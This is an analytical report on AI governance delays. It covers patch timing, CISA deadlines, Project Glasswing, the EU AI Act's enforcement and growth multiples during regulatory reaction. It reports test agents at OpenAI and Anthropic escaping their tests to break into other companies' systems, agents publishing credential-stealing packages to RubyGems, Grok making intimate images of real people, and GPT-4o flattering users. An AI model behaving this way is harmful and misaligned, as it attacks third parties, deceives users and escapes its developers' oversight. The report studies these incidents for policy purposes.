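| 1–31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 156 | 32% |
| 1–2 years | 56 | 11% |
| 2–4 years | 37 | 7% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

An organisation that took 43 days to patch would have been too late for at least 39% of these flaws. But attackers first exploited about 30% of them more than a year after publication, when only neglected machines should still have been vulnerable. The list includes only flaws that attackers exploited, so it doesn't show how likely they are to exploit any particular flaw.

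The trend since 2025 is mixed. The share of flaws exploited on or before publication fell from 29% to 23%, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation shortened from 120 days to 80.

A patch still helps after the first attack, because other attackers follow. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before a patch was available, and three more exploited it after Microsoft released one, according to Help Net Security. Server owners who installed the patch promptly could have kept out the later groups.

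### CISA's deadlines

CISA's 2021 directive gave US federal civilian agencies 14 days to fix most newly listed flaws and six months to fix older ones. On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced it with a directive that sets deadlines according to risk (CISA, 2026). One reason it gave was that AI may leave defenders less time between a patch and the first attacks.

According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), the new deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether the flaw gives them full control. An agency has three days to fix a listed flaw that gives full control and must check whether someone has already broken in. Most other listed flaws have a 14-day deadline, and some lower-risk flaws have 60 days. A flaw that meets none of the four criteria can wait until the system's next major upgrade.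 An agency can sometimes gain time by disconnecting a system from the internet, which lowers the risk immediately.

At one large agency, CISA found that only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline, while 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The directive could therefore free staff to work on the most dangerous flaws. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expects the three-day deadline to apply often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet it.

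Agencies must follow the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for the US government. FedRAMP requires cloud providers to adopt matching rules by the same date, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. No results are available yet. The earlier directive did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines, as SecurityWeek points out, which is a reason for caution about the new ones. Agencies also can't meet a three-day deadline unless a patch or a workaround exists. If attackers exploit a flaw before either exists, the agency has to wait for the software's maker.

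### AI finds flaws faster than maintainers fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own software. Anthropic also searched open-source software itself and published running totals of what it reported. Openwall (2026) recorded the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November:

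| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, the total number of flaws reported grew by about 21 a day and the number patched by about three. The backlog tripled, although the share patched doubled from 6% to 12%. Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November total (*About this dashboard*, 2026), so the number of new reports may be higher than the difference between the two totals.

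Some of the unpatched reports may not describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Outside security firms had checked the other 1,862. Maintainers had patched at most 34% of those, assuming every patch fixed a checked report.

Many of the reports were also recent, but that explains only part of the backlog. Maintainers had received the first 1,596 at least 164 days before the November count, well over the usual 90 days. If all 629 patches had fixed flaws from that group, about 39% of it would have been patched. The real share is probably lower, since some patches must have been for later reports. These figures are approximate because the May count included duplicates and Anthropic doesn't learn of every patch.

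In May, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Like Verizon's median, this average left out the slow cases, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

Reports also pile up before they reach maintainers. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376, or 17%. They confirmed that 94% of those were real, but Anthropic had not yet reported many of the confirmed flaws because it lacked the capacity. The delay can waste work. VulnCheck found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

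Anthropic is describing its own product, and outsiders can't judge most of the findings until it releases the details. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the small number of patches in May "weird" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Publishing the details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic instead publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which anyone can check against the details once they are released.

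Other evidence suggests that AI is increasing the number of reports. Epoch AI examined a spike in published flaws at 21 large software makers and open-source projects, and concluded that it almost certainly happened partly because flaws have become easier to find. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of programmes that rewarded people for finding flaws to a backlog of reports. One of these programmes was for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

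### AI also speeds up repairs

Companies that use AI on their own code have patched flaws much faster. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Anthropic later reported that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had found and fixed 271 flaws for a single version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview. Users of Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. That is about 100 a day across all its customers, compared with about three a day in the open-source projects.

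Anthropic attributes much of the difference to staffing. A company can assign paid staff to its own code and approve a fix immediately, while a volunteer has to understand a stranger's report and find time to deal with it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because Anthropic doesn't report how fast the same companies patched without it, and the flaws in their code may have been easier to fix.

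Few known attacks have used the flaws that Glasswing uncovered. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 126 of these flaws with public CVE entries and found confirmed attacks on only one. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI currently seems more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The count can't establish whether he is right, because most of the flaws were still secret and attackers may find them with their own models.

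Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. When maintainers fix flaws faster, system owners have more patches to install. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Owners can often install several patches in one update, so the work doesn't necessarily grow fivefold, but they still have to test each update and take some systems offline to install it.

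## How long do regulators take to act?

Ten days after the release of the model that made DeepSeek's chatbot famous, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companies behind the chatbot to stop handling Italians' data. The EU took more than five years to write its AI Act and start enforcing the parts that cover such models. Most of the difference is because the Italian regulator already had a law, trained staff and an emergency power, while the EU had to create them.

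How long regulators take also depends on when the count begins. The time to pass a new law can be counted from its proposal or from the event that prompted it, and the time to issue an order under an existing law can be counted from the product's release or from the first complaint. Deadlines for reporting an incident run from when a company realises what happened, which may be months after the event. Unlike the other delays, a slow review before release mainly postpones the model's benefits, because the model has few outside users during the review.

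### Writing a new law

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its powers over general-purpose models, the kind that can do many different tasks, began on 2 August 2026. The whole process took 1,929 days:

| Stage | End date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, from the proposal to signature | 13 June 2024 | 1,149 days |
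| Wait until the law entered into force | 1 August 2024 | 49 days |
| Wait until developers of general-purpose models had duties | 2 August 2025 | 366 days |
| Wait until the Commission could enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 365 days |

Negotiation took about 60% of that time, and lawmakers chose the rest as a transition period. In the last year of the transition, developers already had to assess and reduce the risks of their most advanced models, but the European Commission could not fine them. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes how its AI Office, which supervises these models, used the year for "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The office still tries such talks first and treats its formal powers as a fallback.

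LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the original draft covered only AI systems with a specific purpose, and that lawmakers added a section on general-purpose models during negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Enforcement began three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. The late addition also left gaps, including a definition of "serious incident" that lawmakers never adapted to models.

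Amending the AI Act took 231 days from proposal to signature, a fifth of the time the original Act needed. The European Commission proposed the amendments, a package called the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, which the Commission welcomed as coming "only five months" after the proposal (*EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) dates the signature to 8 July.

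Under the EU's AI Act, duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. A short amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that AI systems built into regulated products, such as machinery, got another 12 months. The amendment did not roll back anything already in force, and it added two bans. The EU can therefore legislate in less than eight months when it faces a deadline, though in this case it used that speed mainly to give companies more time.

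### Using a law that already exists

Italy's regulator acted against ChatGPT and DeepSeek under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The law lets a national authority order a company to stop processing personal data before finishing an investigation.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Italian regulator issued its order 120 days later, on 30 March 2023. The regulator objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. The order came ten days after a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, so the response time is shorter if measured from the fault than from the release.

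OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data and an age check. The regulator kept investigating and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, nearly 21 months after the temporary order. OpenAI said it would appeal. If the regulator had waited for its final decision before acting, the privacy changes might have come much later.

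DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. On 28 January, the Italian regulator sent questions to the companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, two days after sending the questions, the regulator ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

The order had limited reach. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, and because R1 is an open-weight model, anyone in Italy could still download it and run it without sending data to DeepSeek. A privacy order against a company doesn't affect such copies. In this case the copies avoided the privacy problem that worried the regulator, but a fault in the model itself would have remained in all of them.

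Ten days is close to the fastest a regulator can act, so it is a poor guide to the average. Other EU countries apply the same privacy law, but their authorities mostly asked questions or opened inquiries instead of ordering an immediate halt. The Italian regulator had studied the same issues in ChatGPT two years earlier, which probably helped it decide quickly on DeepSeek.

### Grok: two weeks to a block, eleven months to a ban

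In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or in revealing clothes. Grok posted the results publicly. The rate peaked at about 6,700 images an hour, which would add about 160,000 images with each further day.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, about two weeks after the wave began, and Malaysia restricted it the next day. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the UK's Online Safety Act. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then announced on 14 January that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way. The Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's tech chief, discussed the case in an interview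 published the next day (Grobe, 2026, *EU Commissioner Virkkunen urges US to respect EU digital rules*).

X made the main correction before most investigations had got far. The blocks, the threat of fines and the public anger came within days of each other, so it is hard to tell which made the company act. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) describes an international outcry over thousands of nude images, some of them of minors, and a hidden fault would not have produced such pressure.

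The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus a month before the Grok episode. During the negotiations, Parliament pressed for a ban on "nudification" tools, and lawmakers added it to the package. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the first reports about Grok (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Those eleven months included a four-month transition period after the amendment entered into force.

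*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new text, which prohibits selling, operating or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

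A ban can take effect before anyone enforces it. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, that people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. One day is too short to judge a law, but in the week before the ban, 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. X, which has offices, advertisers and a reputation to protect, gave way in about three weeks. The operators of small anonymous websites have much less to lose, so the reach stage may take longest for the services that the ban was still needed for.

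### The first case under the AI Act

In summer 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. These incidents led to the first attempt to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role in the Hugging Face intrusion | 0 |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins | 9 |
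| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | 12 |
| 10 August | The procedural rules for using them enter into force | 20 |
| 26 August | The press reports the Commission's first requests for information under the Act | 36 |
| 9 October | The Commission's scientific advisers hold a special meeting on loss of control | 80 |
| 14 October | Euronews names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients | 85 |
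| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January | 136 |

An official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission about the incidents before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The companies had also traced the incidents to their own models, so the Commission did not have to detect anything itself. Almost all of the time since then has gone into gathering information and deciding what to do.

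The first 12 days were unavoidable because the Commission could talk to the companies but could not compel them to answer. On 26 August, 24 days after the powers began, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. The requests seem to have come in two sets. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026), more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, while a smaller group of leading developers had to answer questions about security and safety, including how they protect models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release.

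The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said it had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among those left out. The two companies were not named until 14 October, in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and demanded more.

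The public learned of the requests on 14 October, 85 days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the Commission may have sent them earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates them to October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that on 9 October Virkkunen described the first requests to leading developers without naming any company. If those included the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission took at most 80 days to send them.

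American authorities used existing law but were not obviously faster. Bot Mutiny lists an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects US consumers, sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, the same day as the Euronews report. The commission had confirmed a wider investigation of AI companies two weeks earlier. Italy saved years in 2023 by using an old law, but an agency still has to decide whether such a law covers an unfamiliar kind of incident.

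On 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that officials wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped the dangerous tests in July, so the delay did not prolong them. In the meantime, the public has no outside check on whether the companies' repairs are good enough. The same four and a half months would be far more harmful if a company denied an incident or failed to stop it.

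### Does the AI Act cover a test?

Part of the delay probably comes from doubt about whether the Commission has the power to act, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents all began in tests and the AI Act excludes some research and testing. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. Another paragraph of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

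Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In his view, its drafters never imagined agents that escape during a test, and it is a stretch to say that a company has put such an agent into service. The exception for real-world testing may not apply, because the term most naturally means a trial that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and neither company meant its models to attack anyone.

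A Commission official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus that leaks from a laboratory. This comparison explains why outsiders need protection, but it doesn't show that the Act provides it.

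LawAI offers a narrower argument that relies less on a broad reading of the Act. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion alongside OpenAI's unreleased research model. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. If one of the models involved was already on the market, the Act could apply to it, and a proper account of the incident would have to include the research model too. This argument might not work in Anthropic's case, because it depends on which models the company had released in the EU at the time of each break-in.

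The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. It would then examine what the company should have foreseen rather than what the agents did outside the test. Developers have had to assess the risks of their most advanced models since August 2025, so it may matter less than it seems that the incidents happened before the Commission's powers began.

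Only a court can settle the dispute. If the Commission acts on the broad reading and loses, it will have spent years on the case, and developers will know that their tests are outside its authority. The Commission therefore has good reason to choose its legal argument carefully, even if that takes an extra month or two.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that most of these developers have signed, turns this into numbers of days. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set their own limits:

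| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
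| California, SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

All of these deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. Under the code of practice, that is when the developer knows or suspects that its model played a part; under SB 53, when it discovers the incident; and under the RAISE Act, when it determines that an incident has occurred. One of the break-ins that Anthropic found in July had gone unnoticed for at least 85 days. In such a case, better monitoring could bring the report forward by almost three months, while cutting a 15-day deadline to three days would bring it forward by 12 days.

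OpenAI met the five-day limit. It linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents on 20 July and told the Commission before disclosing the incident publicly the next day. Anthropic had identified its three incidents by 24 July, so the limit would have expired by 29 July, the day before it went public. The officials Foo quotes did not say when Anthropic notified the Commission.

It isn't certain that either company had to report at all. The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, infringes fundamental rights, or seriously harms property or the environment. LawAI points out that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts. OpenAI did not report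 a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of Ruby software, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal passwords and other credentials.

SB 53 has a higher threshold. In LawAI's analysis, three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require physical harm or very large losses. The theft of a model's parameters counts only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth category covers models that deceive their developers, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that escapes a test and attacks another company would often fit none of these categories. California's governor has asked officials to recommend changes that would cover such cases.

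After a developer reports an incident, officials still have to read the report and decide what to do. Under SB 53, the report only has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a short description. LawAI notes that the law does not let the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. By contrast, the code of practice calls for an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. In the Hugging Face case, the Commission had received its first notice by 21 July, and 36 more days passed before anyone reported a formal request to any company.

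If the deadline is short, such as three days, a developer may have to report a fault before it knows the cause, and it may send officials many reports about faults that turn out to be harmless. Requiring a brief first notice and a fuller account later reduces this problem if someone is available to sort the notices.

### Testing a model before release

The AI Act does not require a government to approve a model before its release. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* explains that developers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market, and that the Commission plans to expand the EU's own testing capacity by 2027. For now, officials depend heavily on what developers tell them.

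Regulators may have to wait for access to a model. The Next Web reports that Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to let the EU examine its Mythos model, months after European officials first asked. Anthropic was keeping the model from the public, but some of its partners were already using it while the officials negotiated.

The European Commission can now require AI developers to give it access to their models for evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission first adopts a decision that lists the access it wants and the deadline for providing it. Officials can ask to use the model through an API, inspect its source code and parameters, or examine the computers it runs on. They can also make the developer stop recording what the evaluators do, so that the developer can't learn the tests. A company that blocks an evaluation can be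 fined for that alone, according to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web.

The regulation sets no fixed length for the evaluation. Finding qualified outside experts could take much of the time, since they must be independent of the developer and normally apply through a public call. The European Commission can skip the call by appointing members of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 experts it has already recruited. The AI Office's own staff is small for the job. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 employees work on AI safety.

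The US government has affected the timing of releases more directly. OpenAI needed its approval for the first partners to use the GPT-5.6 models, and export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 19 days after its release. Users had already begun to rely on Fable 5, so losing it probably disrupted their work more than a later launch would have.

A review tied to a model's release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI did not plan to release the research model behind most of the activity. To cover such cases, a government would have to supervise internal tests, where its powers under the AI Act are most in doubt.

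### Why a slower decision can be better

A regulator that moves too fast may stop something harmless. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied how Italy's ChatGPT block affected programmers, using the activity of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing such blocks rose at the same time. The disruption was short partly because people evaded the order, which also reduced whatever protection it gave them.

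A simple calculation shows when an immediate ban is worth the risk of a mistake. Suppose p is the probability that a model is harmful, H is the net daily cost of leaving a harmful model in service, and B is the daily cost of withdrawing a harmless one. An immediate ban has the lower expected cost if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as

p > B / (H + B)

If the possible harm from a product equals the loss from mistakenly banning it, the regulator should be more than 50% sure of the harm before banning it. If the possible harm is nine times as large as that loss, 10% is enough. If people depend heavily on the product and the suspected harm is only a ninth of what they would lose, the regulator needs to be 90% sure. A regulator can justify a narrow order on weaker evidence because less is lost if the order is a mistake. For example, stopping Grok from editing photographs of real people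 barely affects its other users.

The calculation holds the evidence fixed, but an investigation can improve it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that a model is harmful, and a week of questions would settle the matter. Suppose also that withdrawing a harmless model for a week does as much damage as leaving a harmful one in service for a week. In 100 such cases, an immediate ban would withdraw 60 harmless models for that week, while waiting would leave 40 harmful ones in service. Waiting is the better choice here, but each further week without an answer does as much damage as the first and brings no benefit.

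Due process also takes time, and EU law sets a minimum for part of it. Before the Commission fines a developer under the AI Act, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can see the documents the findings are based on, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the file in full. These steps let the company correct factual errors, which are likely when a technical incident involves hundreds of agents and few outsiders have seen the records. They also make the decision harder to overturn in court.

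Even if the Commission had opened proceedings and sent its findings on 4 December, it could not have issued a fine before 25 December, 157 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The company's right to reply would have accounted for only 21 of those days. The law does little to shorten the rest. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* shows that the Commission has five years from a developer's conduct to impose a fine, and that steps in an investigation interrupt this period.

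Other causes of delay have little to do with fairness. Officials may hesitate for fear of American retaliation. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July 2026, according to The Next Web. Staff shortages delay cases regardless of their strength. Neither cause makes decisions more accurate, so the argument for deliberation justifies only some of the delay.

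The same rules let the Commission order interim measures before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It can keep a model off the market based on an initial finding that the developer has broken the law. Italy's regulator used a similar power against ChatGPT in 2023 and lifted its order within a month. An interim order still requires a law that covers the conduct, so the dispute over testing could delay an emergency measure as well as a fine.

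## By how much does growth outrun reaction?

Euronews reported the EU's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic 85 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. In that time, Google's API traffic would grow about 1.4-fold at its 2026 rate, Anthropic's usage would grow 2.8-fold at its early-2026 rate, and the daily users of DeepSeek's agent could grow as much as 40-fold. If the response takes five days, as it did when GPT-4o began flattering people, even the daily users of DeepSeek's agent would grow by only about a quarter.

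### Growth during four real delays

The table gives the growth factor 2^(R/T) for each doubling time T and reaction time R. OpenAI removed the flattering update five days after starting to release it. Organisations that finished patching an exploited software flaw took a median of 43 days. Some of Anthropic's safety filters were off for about 11 months, and the EU's ban on nudification tools took effect about 11 months after the first reports about Grok.

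| Footprint | Doubling time | 5 days | 43 days | 85 days | 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New default model behind an existing product | No growth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, weekly users | 624 days | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI's compute | 180 days | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Google's API traffic | 167 days | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Claude, monthly app users | 128 days | 1.03 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
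| Servers in the MCP registry | 73 days | 1.05 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 24 |
| Anthropic's revenue and usage, early 2026 | 58 days | 1.06 | 1.7 | 2.8 | – |
| Muse, daily users | 35 days | 1.10 | 2.3 | 5.4 | – |
| DeepSeek's agent, daily users | 16 days | 1.24 | 6.4 | 40 | – |

A dash marks growth that could not plausibly have lasted that long. These are the sums for three of the 85-day figures:

Google: 2^(85/167) = 2^0.51 = 1.4

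Anthropic: 2^(85/58) = 2^1.47 = 2.8

DeepSeek: 2^(85/16) = 2^5.31 = 40

The Google figure needs almost no calculation, because Rijo reports that Google's API traffic rose 40% in the three months to the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's figure describes one exceptional quarter, which Dario Amodei called "too hard to handle" (Fortune, 2026). By the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was growing at about the same pace as Google's traffic.

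DeepSeek's 40-fold growth is best treated as an upper bound. Growth on that scale would take the agent from 1.54 million daily users on 4 November to about 61 million in late January 2027. But percentage growth was already slowing in October. In the four weeks to 4 November, the number of daily users rose by an average of about 40,000 a day. At that pace, the agent would have 4.9 million daily users after 85 days, 3.2 times as many as at the start. October's growth was closer to linear than exponential, so the lower figure is probably the better guide, though another launch like that of the desktop version could speed up growth again.

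The growth multiple also depends on the starting date. DeepSeek released the agent on 13 August, so it went from no users to 1.54 million a day in its first 83 days. Yicai Global also reports that outside developers had made about 35,000 plug-ins for it by early November. For a fault present at release, these totals are more useful than a growth multiple, which can't be calculated from zero.

A new default model has a multiple of 1 in every column, but it can still cause the most exposure. The flattering version of GPT-4o accumulated between 290 million and 2 billion user-days in the four days after it was fully released. Over 85 days, DeepSeek's agent would accumulate about 1.4 billion user-days if it kept doubling every 16 days, or 270 million if it gained users at a constant rate. OpenAI responded quickly to the fault in its default model, yet the exposure was about as large as a 12-week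 delay would allow for one of the fastest-growing agents of 2026. The harm may still differ, because a day of using an agent may do more harm than a day of using a chatbot.

### Which results survive a twofold error?

If growth is twice as fast as estimated, or the reaction takes twice as long, the multiple is squared. If growth is half as fast, or the reaction takes half as long, the result is the square root. Small multiples therefore change little, while large ones can become absurd:

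| Footprint over 85 days | Central figure | Growth half as fast, or reaction half as long | Growth twice as fast, or reaction twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, weekly users | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| Google's API traffic | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic's revenue and usage | 2.8 | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Muse, daily users | 5.4 | 2.3 | 29 |
| DeepSeek's agent, daily users | 40 | 6.3 | 1,600 |

The five-day results are the most robust. Even if DeepSeek's agent grew twice as fast as measured, it would be only 1.5 times as large after five days. The figures for ChatGPT and Google are also fairly reliable, since they are based on a year of data and stay at or below about 2 in every column. For an installed base, an error in the reaction time changes the exposure only by the same percentage.

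The figures for DeepSeek and Muse each depend on a single launch. DeepSeek's estimated doubling time ranges from 14 days, which implies 67-fold growth in 85 days, to 17 days, which implies 32-fold growth. The assumption of exponential growth matters even more. Muse was gaining about 47,000 daily users a day in mid-October, and if it kept adding users at that constant rate, it would grow 2.6-fold in 85 days, compared with 5.4-fold under exponential growth. It is therefore reasonable to expect a successful new agent to more than double during an 85-day delay, but the evidence isn't enough to tell whether it will triple or grow 40-fold.

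The reaction time is also uncertain. After 138 days, the Commission had still not opened formal proceedings. Over a reaction time that long, Google's traffic would grow about 1.8-fold.

### The pacing problem

Lawyers call it the pacing problem when technology "outpaces the speed of governance and regulation", as Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, put it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). Marchant made the argument in 2011 about many technologies, including robotics and biotechnology, according to Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023). The article describes AI as an especially hard case because language models speed up research in other fields and in AI itself.

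If Marchant is right, footprints should grow a great deal while lawmakers work. In the 11-month column, even Google's traffic quadruples, which fits that prediction. The AI Act is a more extreme example. ChatGPT did not exist when the Commission proposed the Act, and its app had reached a billion monthly users shortly before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

The comparison between growth and reaction fits existing law less well. Italy's regulator acted against DeepSeek within ten days, and a product whose users double every 16 days grows only 1.5-fold in that time. Gaining users also doesn't make a law outdated, because a privacy rule can cover a chatbot with a thousand users or a billion. A law becomes outdated when a product does something lawmakers didn't foresee, such as escaping from a test and attacking another company. The multiples measure how much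 a product grows during a delay, not whether the law still fits the technology.

In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant recommends soft law, which means standards, voluntary codes and other rules that the government can't directly enforce. The EU's code of practice, with its deadlines for reporting incidents, is an example. Marchant concedes that soft law is far from perfect but considers it better than the alternatives. It can avoid the years needed to pass a statute, but only for companies that choose to follow it, and it doesn't help them find undiscovered faults.

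### Adaptation buffers

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposes a different comparison in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. When a leading developer first builds a model with a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, few people can use it. The cost of reproducing that ability then falls quickly, until almost anyone can have it. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer, during which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen its defences, for example by securing infrastructure or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

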